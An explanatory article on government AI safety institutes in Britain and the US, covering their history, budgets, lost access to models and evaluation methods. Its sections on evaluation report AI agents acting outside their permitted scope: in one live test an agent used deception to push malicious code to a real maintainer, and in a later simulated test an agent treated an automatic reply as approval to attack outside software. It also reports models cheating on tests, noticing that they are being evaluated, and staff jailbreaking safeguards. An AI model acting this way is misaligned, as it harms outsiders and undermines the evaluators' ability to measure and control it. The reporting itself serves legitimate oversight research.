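# Government AI safety institutes and the erosion of external AI oversight

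## What external oversight of AI is, and how governments came to do it

External oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people who do not work for an AI developer check its models or conduct. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to do some of this checking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Both test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their chief tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and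 monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse.

Organizations outside government can also do external oversight. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, does so when it examines a model built by OpenAI. Testing by OpenAI's own safety team is not external oversight, however good the tests are, because the definition depends only on who employs the tester. It does not specify how much the tester may see or whom the tester has to please, and existing bodies differ a good deal on both.

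### Self-testing, regulation and research

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Matt Clifford, who represented the British prime minister at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, described an example to MPs a week later, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI finished its GPT-4 model in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, largely in-house with a few outside contractors. Clifford thought this the responsible thing to do. The difficulty was that nobody else could check it. In the founding paper for AISI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), officials wrote that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, with no common standard of quality, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify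 the results. An inside team and an outside team might run the same test on the same model and get the same answer. The outside team's answer is worth more to the public because the developer cannot decide what it will be. (OpenAI's contractors are a borderline case. They were not its staff, but OpenAI had hired them.)

A regulator makes or enforces rules and can act against a company that breaks them. AISI does neither. According to its founding paper, it "is not a regulator", it does not certify any system as safe, and it takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its evaluations have no pass mark. If its staff found that a model gave serious help to someone planning a biological attack, they could tell the developer and ministers, and the government's plan was for the companies to respond. Testing and regulation can be combined, since a regulator may rely on outside testers'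 findings, or a law may require developers to give testers access. Britain set up the testing body first and postponed the rules.

The line between oversight and academic research is less sharp, because AISI also does research and publishes some of it in scientific journals. An MP asked Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, how AISI differed from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, Clark (2025) answered that AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, while the Turing Institute does research, trains people and informs public debate. She also mentioned a proposal to move the Turing Institute towards national security and defence, which would make the two more alike. The more durable difference is probably access to models. According to the founding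 paper, companies develop advanced AI largely out of the reach of universities, so an academic group usually studies the models it can get. In October 2026, AISI's website was offering recruits "priority access to top models".

### Why governments wanted their own testers

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and began hiring researchers. That summer the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, decided to hold an international summit on AI safety. He explained the reasons for both in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit.

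Sunak argued that the public should not rely on AI developers "marking their own homework", because the only organisations testing AI for safety were the ones building it. In his view, those organisations had a commercial reason to hurry and did not always know what their models could become capable of. He also argued that only a government could assess some risks, because they involved national security. But he thought it was too early to legislate, since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He therefore announced an AI Safety Institute to build expertise in AI safety inside government.

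Clifford made two of these points more sharply to MPs. He said private companies don't know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. He also said OpenAI could spend six months on testing because it had no significant rival with a chat product at the time. By late 2023 it had rivals, and each further month of testing would be a month without sales. Another reason in the founding paper got less attention. Competition law and trade secret protection limit what AI companies can tell one another about dangers, and a public institute could pass such information between them.

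The argument about homework supports oversight by any competent outsider, whether a non-profit or a ministry. Only the argument about secret knowledge requires the state, and it covers a limited set of dangers, mainly weapons and cyber-attacks. The argument about commercial pressure is a problem for the plan that Sunak adopted. Competition that tempts a company to cut short its own tests also tempts it to release a model before an outside tester has finished, and a tester without legal powers cannot make it wait. Sunak seems to have recognised this. Bracknell News, a local paper, reported in its coverage of the close of the summit that he thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for the moment speed mattered more than laws.

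### The summit and the institutes

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to commission a report on the state of the science, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the writing.

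The more important agreement for oversight came out of a smaller meeting on the second day. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine leading developers of language models had agreed to work with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia so that governments could test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The agreement was voluntary. The organisers had not invited China to that meeting, but Clifford denied that this was because of a quarrel. He said the tests were intrusive and suited countries with a history of security co-operation. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers abroad and Western ones had none in China. One MP objected that this could change, and it has. Chinese developers now publish models that anyone can download and run, and the US centre assessed one of them, Z.ai's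 GLM-5.2, in 2026.

AISI opened on the day the summit closed. The taskforce's researchers became its first staff, and the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. In its press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK Government gave AISI the immediate task of setting up ways to test models before launch. The release includes messages of support from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models AISI was going to examine. These messages were no doubt sincere, but they committed the three heads to very little.

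The United States founded its own institute at the same time. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, promised in the British press release that the two would work "in lockstep", and the UK had already signed partnerships with the American body and, on testing, with Singapore. Neither institute had a model to copy, and staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute wrote a year later that there had been "no playbook" for such a body. The American institute took on much the same core work, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

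Other governments followed. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say that Britain often helped to set them up. The institutes later formed an international network.

Both the British and the American body have changed their names since then, and older documents use the older ones:

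- April 2023: the UK government announces the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 2 November 2023: the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
- 2023: the Biden administration creates the US AI Safety Institute, the date given in Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026).
- 14 February 2025: the British institute becomes the AI Security Institute, as Jackson (2025) reported in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.
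- 3 June 2025: the US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change recorded in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had told federal agencies at the end of September to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

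Below, "AISI" means the British body under either of the names it has had since November 2023, and "the US centre" means the American body under any of its three names.

### What erosion means

Erosion, as the word is used here, is a lasting loss of money, legal power, access, independence or influence by an oversight body.

Money pays for staff and for the computing power needed to run tests. Legal power is a right, set in legislation, to demand a model, a document or an answer. AISI has never had such a right, so it has had little legal power to lose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could grant that right. Access is permission to test a model, above all before its public release. A body with plenty of money but no access can test only what everyone else can already use.

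Independence is the freedom to choose what to test and to report the results without the consent of a minister or a developer. Influence means that someone with the power to act, such as a developer, minister or regulator, does something different because of a finding. Influence is the hardest of the five to observe from outside, because a developer that fixes a fault before release may never say who found it. Budgets are much easier to see, so news readers tend to hear more about money than about influence.

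The definition is vague about what counts as "lasting." A week's delay is clearly not erosion and the repeal of a law is, but there is no natural threshold between them.

AISI's experience in the autumn of 2026 falls in between, and shows how far the five can diverge. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already kept the newest version of its Mythos model from AISI without explanation. With the White House request, the company declined to submit a model for testing for the second time within a month, as Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The US government dropped the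 request after 17 days. On 24 October the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the money was in the Budget four days later.

The money came about two weeks after AISI's access had returned, so its budget was never growing while its access was cut off. But within five weeks one of the five, access, had fallen and recovered, and another, funding, had risen. Both governments seem to have been reacting to a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other people's computer systems. The US government insisted on seeing American models first, and the British government paid for more testing. The extra money will pay for testers and computing time, but it could not have made up for the lost access, because no sum from the Treasury would have obtained a model that its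 developer had agreed to hold back.

AISI had no legal power before or after those weeks. It is harder to judge whether its influence changed. In the week of the White House request, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations proposing AISI for a leading role in AI safety worldwide. The request is unlikely to have helped his case.

Whether anyone was weakening AISI that autumn depends on which of the five one considers, and on the date. The institute looked weaker on 1 October if judged only by its access to models, but stronger than ever on 28 October if judged only by the Budget. On the strict definition the interruption in access was not erosion, because it ended. But it showed that a government other than Britain's could stop the supply of models by asking, and this remained true after access was restored. On the day he announced the restored access, Kanishka Narayan,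 the British AI minister, said in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

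## What a government evaluation of an AI model involves and what it can show

When a developer gives AISI access to a model, often before release, the institute's staff test it for a handful of dangers and write up what they find. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament dated 28 April (Narayan, 2026), put the number of models tested at over 30, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The number must be higher now, because AISI has since published findings on at least five newer models. The US centre's figure of more than 40, from May 2026, counts evaluations, and one model may go through several, so the two totals don't show which body has done more.

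### From a risk to a result

An evaluation starts with the choice of a risk to test for, which limits everything that follows. The AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on dangers to national security and public safety, which in practice has mostly meant cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that act without human direction. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI also scored models on simplified versions of two more speculative dangers, AI speeding up AI research and AI copying itself onto other computers. A model can score low on all of these and still be dangerous in a way nobody has written a test for.

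Testers next turn the risk into tasks with a checkable result. They can't have a model attack a real hospital, so for cyber-attacks AISI uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI sorts these into four difficulty levels, and a person typically needs ten or more years of experience to complete a task at the top level. Each exercise tests a narrow skill, so to test attacks that string many skills together, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a sequence of obstacles between the starting point and the target.

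If the model is going to run commands and attack software, the testers then put it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from their own systems. AISI builds its sandboxes out of virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones).

AISI does much of this with Inspect, its own testing software, which it released as open source in April 2024. Inspect handles the parts that most tests share. It lets testers write and vary the instructions a model receives, gives the model tools, runs exchanges over many turns, and grades the answers, if necessary with a second model. That second model can also make mistakes, and AISI has published a statistical method for checking how reliable such graders are. AISI's publications list also includes Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests (November 2024), and a toolkit for building sandboxes (August 2025). Because the software is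 public, a university or a foreign institute can run the same published test in the same way and check whether it gets the same result.

A model's first score is often a poor guide to what it can do, so evaluators try to draw out the most it can do, a process called elicitation. They may improve the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and keeps it on task. They may let it use more tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, which are the usual measure of how much computing it has used. For tests of ability, AISI also switches off the developer's filters against misuse, with the developer's agreement, to find out what the filters are blocking. The results therefore describe a model that the public can't normally get.

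A language model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task and then review what happened. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, staff reviewed 6,390 records of test runs. They found models refusing to do the task and tools malfunctioning, either of which can make a capable model look weak. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, because an unnoticed cheat counts as a success. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

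AISI compares models' scores with human performance to help interpret them. It timed human experts on over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses these times to estimate the length of task, measured in expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. The method was already reaching its limits with newer models, because only six tasks in the set would take a person eight hours or more, AISI had few human timings for those six, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.

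AISI tests safeguards separately, with the filters on and its own staff trying to get past them. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from AISI's parent department, reported that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. However, the time AISI's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The US centre does similar work. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's staff found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine them with another technique into an attack that worked about half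 the time.

Finally, the testers report weaknesses and possible remedies to the developer, and Narayan told Parliament that this leads to changes in models before release. Ministers get the results too. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the prime minister had AISI's latest cyber findings before he spoke about control of AI on 30 November 2026, a day before the public saw them.

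### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

AISI's best-known range is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has around 20 machines in four sections, with a protected database at the far end. The model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches the database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

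In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. At the end of that month AISI reported two complete attacks in ten attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In May it reported three out of ten for GPT-5.5, without explaining the change, and six for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

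| Model | AISI's report | Complete attacks | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | End of April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated from AISI's counts by the exact binomial method. This is roughly the range of true success rates for which the model's score would not be surprising. The intervals are very wide, and whether that matters depends on the question being asked.

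One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, provided it didn't cheat. An attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable tool. If the model's real success rate were 30% and the attempts were independent, three tries would produce at least one complete attack about two times in three.

Comparisons between models are much less reliable. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and the earlier version in three of ten. If the two had been equally good, chance would still have split the nine successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time, so those counts alone don't show that the newer version was better. Other evidence suggests it was, since it also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

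Failures are weaker evidence than successes. AISI gave several older models only five attempts at the full budget. A model that could complete the attack one time in ten would fail all five about 59% of the time, so the fact that no earlier model solved it doesn't prove that none could. This is one reason AISI also counts the steps each model completes. Mythos Preview's first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, which is more informative than three successes against none. But each step depends on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck on one step can't show whether it could have done the later ones. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, so AISI drew no conclusions about its ability to attack such equipment.

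Another weakness of The Last Ones, which more runs wouldn't have fixed, is that no security team defends the network and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access.

The institute responded with a harder range called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In results published on 1 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it was able to finish, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Even on a cautious reading, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 73% in those conditions.

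The doubt is now about the test conditions. A configuration error let the models reach protected parts of the network without the break-in that AISI had meant to require. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats from AISI, including that it had turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons and that no person or AI was responding to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI thinks the models could do better with larger budgets or a human steering them. The test conditions therefore overstated the models' abilities in some ways and probably understated them in others.

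Sceptics have a broader objection to tests like these. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to treat a cyber range score as a forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt the scores themselves, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had filters that AISI had put some effort into removing.

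Zero Energy was also useful for only a very short time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Once every new model can solve a range, the range can no longer distinguish between them.

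### Six hundred questions about chemistry

An evaluation can also resemble a written exam. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for AI, made in partnership with the US centre and published in autumn 2026. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the questions as "dual-use", meaning that an honest researcher might well ask them but the answers could also help someone make something harmful. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them.

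Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They generally got about half of the 600 questions right, and the best got about 67%. With that many questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so DualChem can detect much smaller differences between models than ten runs of a cyber range can.

On safeguards, Scale's researchers expected models to refuse questions that carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer those with low risk and high benefit. They found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, called this the most surprising result.

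Scale says it wanted to know how much a novice could gain from a model, which specialists call uplift. Exam scores are only indirect evidence of uplift. A model might answer correctly but explain the answer too poorly to help, or a novice might follow a good explanation and still fail in the lab. To measure uplift directly, testers would need to compare people attempting the work with and without the model, which is slower and, with dangerous chemistry, hard to do safely.

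A written exam is also easy to spoil. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, pointed out that models learn widely distributed tests. Scale has withheld DualChem's data for that reason, so outsiders can't check the questions. Anyone can check the tests in AISI's public collection, but any developer's training data may come to include them.

### Too little computing, too little time

Every test has a stopping point, usually a token limit, and AISI has become increasingly worried about where it is set. AISI published early evidence in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular. AISI's *More compute, more capability* made the fuller argument, which MLex covered on 3 July 2026 in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*.

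AISI tested models on the same tasks with progressively higher token limits. On the institute's cyber exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Tasks that would take a person longer also required more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of cyber task they could complete from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones, so testing with a low limit also makes progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

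Extra computing doesn't always improve results. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code. AISI keeps the 2.5 million limit for its long-running trend because it allows older and newer models to be compared, and because without a limit the newest models succeed so often that the method can't produce an estimate. Readers could mistake the trend figure for the most a model can do.

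AISI warns that the most informative evaluations may be expensive. The token bill for a single range is modest. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so all twelve runs probably cost about $2,000, and the five months of skilled work spent building the range must have cost far more. Computing costs rise when testers repeat long runs across many tasks, several models and a series of budgets.

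Time is harder to get. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, and twelve runs of that length in a row would take about three weeks. Testers can do the runs at the same time, but they also have to read the records, repair faulty tasks and investigate anything unusual before a launch date that the developer sets.

The evidence that short deadlines distort results is mostly indirect. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested before release was weaker than one it received afterwards, and AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimates substantially. A pre-release test therefore covers only one version of a model. Results can also be published long after release. OpenAI published the safety document for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and AISI published that model's Zero Energy results almost three months later.

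### Live networks and simulated ones

In July 2026 AISI's own testing put outsiders at risk. It was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, and had deliberately left the models connected to the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that in 10 of the 122 runs an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used deception to try to persuade the volunteer responsible for it, who refused. AISI shut the runs down within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of resulting harm.

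AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in the same run. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, included unsanctioned actions, although most of the actions occurred in one long episode.

AISI accepted a good part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task by the intended route. AISI didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. Its monitoring wasn't designed to watch a test as it happened. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. But these mistakes don't explain everything, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had all it needed to solve the task properly. AISI now requires staff to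 justify internet access each time, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

Two months later AISI looked for the same kind of behaviour in a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with the cyber filters off, using a simulation that could not affect real people. The test measured the model's tendency to attack targets outside its permitted scope when it had the chance, not its skill at doing so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Unlike the older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it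 sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had recognised in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

The comparison between the three models seems informative, since they went through similar tests. The 29.2% figure is harder to interpret. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that detects signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would in real use. It might break rules more freely because nothing is at stake, or behave better because it may be under observation. AISI said only that it was possible the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

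Models are quite good at working out where they are being run. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes and took precautions to prevent this, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Developers have the same problem with their own tests. OpenAI warned in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should take into account its findings about the model noticing evaluations.

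A sealed simulation protects bystanders but may give the model more clues that nothing in it is real. An open connection is more realistic but can bring the model into contact with real people, as AISI found in July. Even then, AISI could not say when the agent understood that the people were real.

AISI knew what to look for in the September test because it had seen similar behaviour in July. This is a further limitation of the test, and better simulations won't remove it. AISI described information from past incidents as a valuable tool, but how to spot a kind of failure that no earlier model has shown is, in its words, an "urgent and open technical question".

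## Money and staff

Government testers depend more on regular income than on a large founding grant, because they have to replace each cyber range once every new model can solve it. Yearly budgets are therefore the figures to compare, but press reports often mix them with totals. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the British government's backing for AISI at £360 million (about $480 million) and the US centre's funding for the year at about $10 million. The £360 million must cover several years, because AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 was only £60 million. AISI's yearly budget is about eight times the US centre's, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November, rather than 48 times, the ratio between the Star's two figures.

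### Budgets and headcounts

The £60 million dates from the 2025 spending review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. AISI's parent department, DSIT, then published a plan for dividing up its research money, covering nine organisations and programmes (DSIT, 2025). AISI was to receive £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. According to a footnote, this would "maintain current operations".

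If inflation ran at 2% a year, AISI's £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 16% less than its £66 million did in 2025/26. DSIT's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation over the same period. Of the nine lines in the plan, only AISI's budget and the UK's contribution to EU programmes were lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supports high-risk science, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million.

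These were plans, and DSIT warned that it might move money between years or cut programmes that disappointed. In 2026 Andy Burnham's government decided to disband DSIT and replace it with a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told peers that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. He asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum.

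AISI had more money after the change. The extra £120 million, confirmed in the October Budget, is for testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The trade body techUK, which had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, counted the Budget's AI security funding as new money in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

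The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million has to last, although the same release gave a three-year period for a smaller item, £23 million for an institute studying the economics of AI. If AISI spreads the money over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. If it has to spend everything in one year, its budget would triple to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million. The difference matters most for hiring. An institute can spend a one-off sum on computing, but it can't responsibly offer someone a permanent post without knowing that it can still pay the salary in 2029.

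DSIT (2026) reported in its last annual accounts that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical employees. The US centre is much smaller, and ABC News describes it as tiny. It has lost staff and has no permanent director.

| Body | Resources | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI | £100 million in initial funding | Announced April 2023 | British government |
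| AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | DSIT, research plans |
| AISI | £60 million a year (£240 million in total) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT, research plans |
| AISI | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026, no period stated | HM Treasury |
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | Accounts for 2025/26 | DSIT, annual report |
| US centre | $10 million a year | 2026 | ABC News |

The Star lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. None of them is likely to have more money than AISI, which Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating the most advanced models. The EU's AI Office is harder to compare because it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as evaluating models, so its budget and headcount would be a poor guide to how much testing it can afford.

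### What the money buys

An evaluator mostly needs people and computing. The people include researchers, engineers who build ranges and sandboxes, and outside specialists, such as the experts AISI times on its cyber tasks. Computing includes the machines that host the tests and use of the model itself, for which developers normally charge by the token. AISI also funds outside work through a grant scheme that DSIT opened in March 2025 (DSIT 2025). The scheme supports researchers and non-profits anywhere in the world and gives priority to security work that would not happen otherwise.

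GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, testing five models on 100 tasks, ten times each, would take 5,000 runs and cost $840,000. That is about 1% of AISI's £60 million and more than 8% of the US centre's $10 million. The estimate may be high because most tasks are shorter than Zero Energy, but higher token limits would raise the cost.

Labour costs add up too. If a technical employee costs £150,000 a year, including pension and payroll taxes (an illustrative figure, not AISI's pay scale), ten people working full time on Zero Energy for five months would have cost £625,000, about as much as the 5,000 runs. Ten more engineers would also have to be recruited before they could start, while the runs can be scheduled in parallel.

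Finding technical staff is hard because AISI recruits from the same small pool as the companies whose models it tests, and those companies can offer shares as well as salaries. AISI competes in other ways, such as advertising early access to models, and some people prefer public service. Giving 100 technical staff another £100,000 each would cost £10 million a year, one-sixth of AISI's budget before the October increase. The extra £120 million could cover that for 12 years, if the institute spent it on nothing else and civil service pay rules allowed it. The same rise for 100 staff at the US centre would cost more than the centre's entire budget.

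Dividing budget by headcount makes the gap between the two bodies easier to see. AISI's £60 million budget is £600,000 for each of 100 technical staff, or about $800,000 at the exchange rate of late October 2026. The true figure is somewhat lower because AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The budget also pays for computing, contractors, grants and non-technical staff, so the figure is not an average salary. Paying 100 technical staff £150,000 each would take a quarter of the budget.

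If the US centre spent the same amount for each technical employee, its $10 million would support about 12 people. It could employ more by spending less on everything else. At about $200,000 each, 25 people would take half the budget, leaving $5 million for computing, contractors and administration, and 50 would take all of it. None of these numbers is the centre's real headcount, and its parent, NIST, may provide some help outside the $10 million. But the range is probably about right, and that is a small team to cover subjects that include cyber-attacks, chemical weapons and the safeguards on every major American model.

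### Set against a developer's spending

Anthropic, one of the companies whose models both bodies test, had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is about $33 million a day. AISI's £60 million would cover those expenses for about two and a half days, and the US centre's yearly budget would cover them for a little over seven hours. If AISI had £100 million a year, it could cover four days.

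It is easy to read too much into this comparison, because Anthropic's expenses include serving its customers and developing new models, and checking a product usually costs far less than making it. A crash-test laboratory, for example, doesn't need a carmaker's budget. A more useful comparison would be with what Anthropic spends on testing its own models, which must be a small part of the total.

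Large developers set the market wage for the people AISI wants to hire, so the institute's wage bill depends partly on how well the AI industry is doing. They can also run far more tests on a model than an outsider can, including tests with very large token budgets, because they can use their own computers at cost. An outside tester that runs out of money or time may report a lower level of ability than the developer has already seen. How much this happens in practice is uncertain, since AISI's published budgets are already large.

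### £200 million in credits for the biosecurity lab

The October package contained a number larger than AISI's increase: up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Several reports mentioned it next to AISI's £120 million, and a reader could easily conclude that the companies are now funding the body that tests them. They are not, at least not through this scheme. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation that uses AI to spot disease outbreaks early and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is putting in £100 million. (Reid's article gives these sums in euros, but the government announced them in pounds.)

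The companies' share is not cash. The Cabinet Office describes two slightly different offers:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in "compute and model credits", along with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
- Anthropic will provide *up to* £100 million in model credits, access to its models and dedicated technical support.

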